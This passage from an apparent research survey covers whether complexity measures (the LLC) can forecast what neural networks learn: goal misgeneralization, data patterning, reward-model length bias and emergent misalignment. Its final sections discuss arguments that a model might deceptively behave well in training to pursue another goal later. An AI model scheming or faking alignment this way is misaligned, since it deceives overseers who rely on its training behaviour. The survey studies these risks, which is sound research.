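Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment on digits with an extra pixel provides better evidence, because the pixel's brightness determined whether networks trained with SGD or Muon did better on images without it. Brightness doesn't change λ, because a network can offset it by rescaling the weights from the pixel, so the effect must come from training or from the prior. When the pixel indicated a different digit from the one in the image, networks trained with SGD mostly followed the digit's shape, while those trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. Both groups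 were trained on the same data, so complexity alone can't explain which feature they used.

A preference for simple rules can also help. Pezeshki and colleagues note that if the strongest features remain reliable on new data, limiting how much a network learns the weaker ones can prevent overfitting. In Marty and colleagues' setting B, the added complexity of memorizing watermarks kept networks using the robust rule.

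Something similar may have happened in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which trained CoinRun agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. These agents then found coins anywhere in the level. "Go to the coin" was probably simpler than any rule that also depended on the coin being near the right-hand end. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, however, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

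### How much disambiguating data does it take?

Data can separate a goal from its proxy only if some examples reward one and not the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of levels that do this in three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner in the first and on a dish in the second, and the third used keys and chests.

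| Task | Share of data that separates goal and proxy | Result of standard training |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% | Goal misgeneralization much less common |
| Cheese in the corner | Less than about 10% | Agent follows the proxy |
| Keys and chests | Less than about 10% | Agent follows the proxy |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | Agent follows the intended goal |
| Blond or dark hair | 0.85% | 40% accuracy on blond men |

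A small share of disambiguating data can therefore be enough, but the amount needed varies at least tenfold between similar tasks. Langosco and colleagues tested no shares between 0% and 2% in CoinRun, so the threshold there could be below 2%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't depend on simplicity. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops at any policy within ε of the best average reward. If the share of disambiguating levels is at most ε, training can stop at a policy that always pursues the proxy. The proof doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

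One proposed solution is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the program that chooses the levels, called the adversary, keeps selecting those. An ideal version of this method provably prevents goal misgeneralization. In Bayesian terms, a larger share of disambiguating levels increases the proxy's extra regret, so the switch from the proxy to the true goal should take fewer episodes.

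In the corner maze, every method of this kind worked when disambiguating levels made up 1% of the underlying data. The most advanced method, which could edit levels and calculate regret exactly, worked in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. When it had to estimate regret from the agent's results, it did worse than standard training on keys and chests. The methods need a reward that favors the intended goal in the disambiguating levels, and they can't select levels that never occur. When the data contained no disambiguating levels, the level-editing method succeeded only if its edits could create them.

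Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training agents for substantially longer in the dish maze, using standard training, made them only slightly more robust. Sample size alone explains this poorly. The agents kept receiving new levels, so longer training also meant more data. Because a proxy's extra regret is proportional to the share of disambiguating levels, training for ten times as long should, by the formula, lower the required share by a factor of eight or nine. The proxy may limit what the agent can learn, since an agent that always heads for the dish rarely reaches cheese elsewhere and so rarely gets the reward that would teach it to look for cheese.

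## Can complexity estimates forecast what a model will learn, and when?

The formula for the critical sample size can predict when a learner should give up a proxy, but only if we already know the loss and λ of both the proxy and the intended rule. To forecast a real training run, we would also need a list of the solutions the network might reach and a way to convert sample size into training steps for a model of a given size. Researchers can supply only some of this today:

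| What a forecast needs | What is available |
|---|---|
| Candidate solutions | Nearly complete lists for toy tasks; for language models, mostly mechanisms that researchers found after training |
| The loss of each solution | Easy to calculate if the solution has a formula, as ridge regression does |
| The λ of each solution | Exact values for small models and deep linear networks; otherwise, estimates from networks that have already learned the solution |
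| Conversion from sample size to training steps | Curves fitted to earlier runs of the same kind |
| The effect of model size | No general rule |

The main obstacle to forecasting is that researchers can usually estimate λ only after some network has learned the solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective. Researchers detect transitions and match them to known events after training, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. Wurgaft and colleagues did forecast when transformers would start to memorize, but they measured complexity by the length of compressed code rather than by the LLC.

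A forecast could be far off even with estimates for every solution. In the gridworld, the average LLC estimates for the second and third policies differed by about 200. If the two estimates vary independently between agents, that difference has a standard deviation of about 97, so the predicted switch for a single agent would be uncertain by roughly half. If the true loss gap is half the estimated one, a switch predicted at 9,100 examples would come near 19,800. If, in addition, evidence accumulates only with the square root of the number of training steps, the switch would take nearly five times as many steps as predicted.

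### Forecasts that do without λ

Some forecasts are based on how often a skill is needed rather than how complex it is. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats a network's knowledge as a set of separate skills, each of which the network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first.

Suppose the kth most common skill helps on a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and every skill lowers the loss by the same amount where it helps. A network that has learned the K most common skills then has a remaining loss proportional to 1/K^a. If each skill uses the same number of parameters, K is proportional to model size. With a = 0.5, a model four times as large has half the remaining loss. The total loss can therefore fall smoothly as models grow, even if each skill appears suddenly.

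Michaud and colleagues found this pattern in networks that learned many parity problems of unequal frequency. For language models, they grouped predictions with similar gradients. They found that the group sizes roughly matched the rate at which loss falls with scale, but called this result tentative.

The free energy formula gives the same order if all skills are equally complex. Suppose each skill adds 50 to λ and lowers the loss by 1 on the examples where it helps. Ignoring constant terms, a Bayesian learner would add a skill that helps on one example in 1,000 near n = 671,000, and one that helps on one example in 10,000 near n = 7.9 million. But if the rarer skill added only 5 to λ, the learner would add both at the same time. So frequency is enough for a forecast only when skills are similarly complex.

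Frequency also isn't enough to predict when a network will learn a skill if some skills are harder to find than others. The fourth-order direction in Bardone and Goldt's data was present as often as the covariance direction, but their neuron learned it much later. The time to learn a skill can also depend on which other skills the network has. *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) found that networks sometimes have to train on broad data to learn a narrow skill, because simpler skills in the broad data make the narrow one easier to learn. Learning simpler terms also makes harder ones easier to learn in Abbe and colleagues' staircases.

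Developers also extrapolate directly from smaller models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. On a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, larger earlier models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

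Extrapolation is hardest when small models score no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without fine-tuning.

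These methods don't require a list of solutions, which makes them much more practical than a forecast based on the free energy. But they predict how well a model will do on a task, not which rule it will use, and two rules with the same score can behave very differently on new inputs.

### Changing a solution's complexity

A solution's λ depends on the data. If λ influences which rule a network learns, changing the data to raise one rule's λ should make networks learn that rule less often. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this with small transformers that had to recognize correctly nested parentheses.

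The transformers could solve the task with either of two rules. The nesting rule checks that every opening parenthesis is paired with a later closing one, with none left over. The counting rule checks only that there are equal numbers of each. Both rules accept `(()())` and reject `((((`, but only the counting rule accepts `)(`, where the closing parenthesis comes first. The training data contained no sequences on which the rules differ, so both classified it perfectly. A transformer's answers on the excluded sequences showed which rule it had learned.

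To choose the changes, Wang and Murfet sampled parameters around transformers that had learned each rule. For each of 1,024 training examples, they measured the covariance between the loss on that example and the overall loss. The example's susceptibility is this covariance, up to sign and a constant factor. It predicts how the LLC would change if the example became slightly more common.

Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two more parentheses of one type than of the other, and closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for much of the sequence. The susceptibilities predicted that adding almost nested sequences would make the nesting rule more complex, and that adding almost equal sequences would make the counting rule more complex.

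For each kind, Wang and Murfet made a dataset by replacing some of the incorrect sequences in the training data with sequences of that kind. They estimated the LLC of existing transformers on the new data, then trained 100 new transformers on each dataset.

| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Average accuracy of new transformers on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
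| Original | None | None | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Nesting rule rises | Nesting rule rises, counting rule hardly changes | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Counting rule rises | Both fall, nesting rule by more | 49.7% |

When the data contained more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 transformers learned the counting rule. With more "almost equal" sequences, the nesting rule became more common, as intended, but the LLC did not change as predicted. The nesting rule became simpler relative to the counting rule only because its own LLC fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a method that assumes very small ones.

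This is good evidence that LLC measurements can help choose data that changes what a network learns, but weaker evidence that the change in λ caused the result. An "almost nested" sequence goes wrong only at the end, so a partly learned nesting rule can easily miss the error, while a counting rule catches it. Besides changing λ, adding such sequences therefore gives gradient descent a stronger signal to learn the counting rule.

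The transformers trained on the original data also don't look like samples from a posterior. The dataset had 200,000 examples, so if the two rules differed in λ by 1, the posterior odds would be about 200,000 to 1, ignoring constant factors. Yet some transformers learned one rule and some learned the other. The random initial weights and the order of the examples must have influenced which rule each one learned.

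In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet targeted the mechanism that copies repeated sequences in a language model with 3 million parameters. They used the susceptibilities of individual attention heads to find the relevant tokens, then changed how much those tokens counted in training. The mechanism barely formed when the tokens had no weight, and it formed earlier and more strongly when they had four times the usual weight. Almost any theory would predict that removing repeated sequences prevents the mechanism from forming, so the result mainly shows that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens.

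Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall in larger models, because the compute needed for training grows faster than the compute needed to measure a checkpoint.

### Estimates at a billion parameters and above

Researchers have applied the LLC or related estimators to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. These models are small compared with the leading language models, and the estimates are already hard to interpret. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked the estimates against a mechanism they had identified independently.

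Ji and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B chooses the right closing bracket. The model has 144 components (attention heads and feedforward layers). They removed components and altered their outputs, and found that 26 take part in the task. They then examined all 144 at 154 checkpoints.

With its usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times that weight's typical size, which was enough to change the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this made the samples reflect almost only the prior. Ji and colleagues therefore used only samples that preserved the predictions. The resulting estimate came almost entirely from curvature, with the next correction typically making up about 0.03% of it. In Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer, by contrast, the LLC estimates showed changes that curvature did not, but that sampler could move much further from the trained weights.

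At the end of training, components with larger LLC estimates tended to matter more for the bracket task, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Changes during training are more important for forecasting. Outside the 26 components, changes in a measure of how many directions the data constrain correlated at 0.47 with changes in a component's importance. Among the 26, the correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by having stronger effects along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't increase the number of constrained directions.

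The count would therefore be a poor warning that this mechanism was growing. The less restricted sampler did track how well the model represented the distance to the last open bracket, which the local measures missed. That could make it useful in practice, but it doesn't measure the λ in the free energy formula. These results all come from one model and one artificial task.

### From data to dispositions

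Forecasts of ability are usually about tasks we can test. Dispositions, such as a preference for long answers or the pursuit of a particular goal, are harder to forecast because they may affect what a model does only in situations nobody has tested.

*You Are What You Eat* argues that AI alignment requires understanding how data shapes a network's internal structure, because that structure determines how the network behaves on new inputs. The paper compares AI development to industrial chemistry. Developers control the ingredients and can predict the loss from scaling laws, but they don't know the resulting model's other properties in advance. Most alignment methods, including instruction tuning and training on human feedback, also work by changing the data, so they affect the internal structure only indirectly.

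On this view, correctly specifying what we want isn't enough, because a learner with limited data can still prefer a simpler, misaligned solution. The paper considers the objections that alignment may not require this kind of understanding and that the understanding may be out of reach. In response, it argues that we shouldn't expect shallow, empirical knowledge of such a powerful technology to keep us safe.

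The parentheses experiment supports the central claim on a small scale. Every training example fit both rules, but the mix of examples determined what the transformers did with new sequences. The experiment doesn't show whether a large model's goals can be traced to its data in a similar way.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried the approach in a larger model, on the bias reward models have toward long, heavily formatted answers. In open datasets of human preferences, people choose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong one. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this happens because length is a simpler rule.

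In one study, researchers used susceptibilities to predict how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the model's loss on a benchmark. They then reweighted the comparisons and retrained a 9-billion-parameter reward model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those comparisons they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

| Type of comparison | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
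|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Wrong answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The model relied less on style, and its overall accuracy at judging answers hardly changed. When the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy rose by 36 percentage points on chat questions but hardly changed on code.

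There was also a serious side effect on safety-related questions that a model should answer, where accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the correct answer was the longer or more formatted one. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small class of training comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the explanation with a further experiment. Their target had combined all subjects, so it did not prevent a drop in this one. Setting a separate target for each subject slightly improved overall accuracy on the benchmark, but accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

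The same weights also reduced the bias in 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models from the same family, and to some extent in a model from another family. Measurements on one model can therefore help predict which data will produce a disposition in a larger one. This is probably the most useful result here for forecasting, although it concerns one kind of bias and doesn't use λ.

### Is general misalignment easier to learn than narrow misalignment?

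Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow fault, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It might happen because "give harmful advice" requires less precise changes to the weights than "give harmful advice only about medicine". If the two solutions fit the fine-tuning data equally well, the posterior would favor the general one.

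To test this, we need a narrowly misaligned model to compare with the generally misaligned one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative solutions by fine-tuning on one narrow dataset with different learning schedules. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned on other subjects while reaching a similar or lower training loss. We would expect this if the narrow solution is hard to reach, but it doesn't show that the narrow solution is more complex, because a simple solution can still lie far from where fine-tuning starts.

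The starting model seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning, and used it to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. This method forecasts a disposition without using a complexity estimate.

In Bayesian terms, the pretrained weights act as a strong prior. Fine-tuning datasets are small, so the constant terms could easily outweigh a difference in λ. The change a model needs can also be very small compared with its size. Urdshals and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting 200 parameters gave a language model with 335 million parameters about 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. They add that it is unclear how this figure relates to the complexity of the whole model. An LLC estimate for the whole model may therefore be of little use for predicting how easy a particular change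 is.

How easily a model gains or loses a disposition can also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but this turned out to be largely because the examples differed in length. Once the lengths were equalized, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The number of examples needed to produce a disposition is therefore an unreliable measure of its complexity unless the datasets are closely matched.

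### Can we infer goals or deception from simplicity?

Some researchers have used simplicity to argue about dispositions that nobody has measured. In *How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger considers a model that behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. He argues that almost any long-term goal would give the model a reason to behave well, so training could settle on whichever is simplest. A model that behaves well because it has the intended goal must represent that particular goal, which may be more complex.

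Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and doubts that simplicity favors deception by much. A capable model already has to understand what its developers want, so specifying that as its goal might take very little extra information. A deceptive model also has to work out when and how to deceive, which takes computation that an honest model could spend on the task.

In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the related argument that deception is likely because many more goals lead to deceptive behavior than to honest behavior. They reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks almost never generalize, because many more functions memorize the training data than generalize from it.

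Singular learning theory supports part of this reply, because a single rule that occupies a large volume of parameter space can outweigh an enormous number of others. But the theory doesn't predict whether honest or deceptive dispositions occupy more volume. Researchers could use current estimators to find out only if they already had networks with each disposition.

If an honest and a deceptive policy had the same loss, a difference of 2 in λ would favor the policy with the lower λ by about a trillion to one after a million examples, ignoring constants. This holds only if the losses are exactly equal and training selects solutions as the posterior does. Levine considers it a central open question whether training does so.

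Wang and Murfet suggest using data to raise the complexity of undesirable solutions, such as a general tendency to seek resources. Developers would have to specify which internal structures they want to prevent. Deleting bad examples might not work, because the same pattern can be spread across many examples that each look harmless. Wang and Murfet present these applications as future possibilities.

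### Simple according to what?

Arguments about goals usually rely on how briefly we can describe each goal. Description length can be a poor guide to λ, as it was for the gridworld policies of Elliott and colleagues. Because λ also depends on the architecture, changing the architecture can change which of two goals is simpler.

Levine proposes a small test of whether solutions with low λ also have readable mechanisms. The network adds numbers modulo 5 with nine hidden neurons that square their inputs. The question is whether every exact solution with the smallest λ uses the circular algorithm, with one frequency per neuron. A single exception would show that a solution with the smallest λ need not be one a person would recognize as simple.

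The input encoding can matter as much as the architecture. Levine describes a one-dimensional version of CoinRun with a policy that is linear in its inputs. In this setup, the encoding determines whether the agent learns the proxy or the goal, and the random start has no effect.

For example, suppose the policy has two inputs, a constant 1 and k times the distance to the coin, where the distance is negative if the coin is on the left. It moves right if the weighted sum of these inputs is positive. During training, the coin is always at least one step to the right. With the logistic loss, long training brings the weights into the ratio 1 to k, so the agent moves left only if the coin is more than 1/k² steps to its left. At k = 2, it goes toward any coin on the left, but at k = 0.5, it moves right even when the coin is three steps to the left.

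Both encodings contain the same information and allow the same policies, so comparing the policies cannot predict the difference. For nonlinear networks, the problem is unsolved even when the network has only two hidden neurons and the coin never moves during training.
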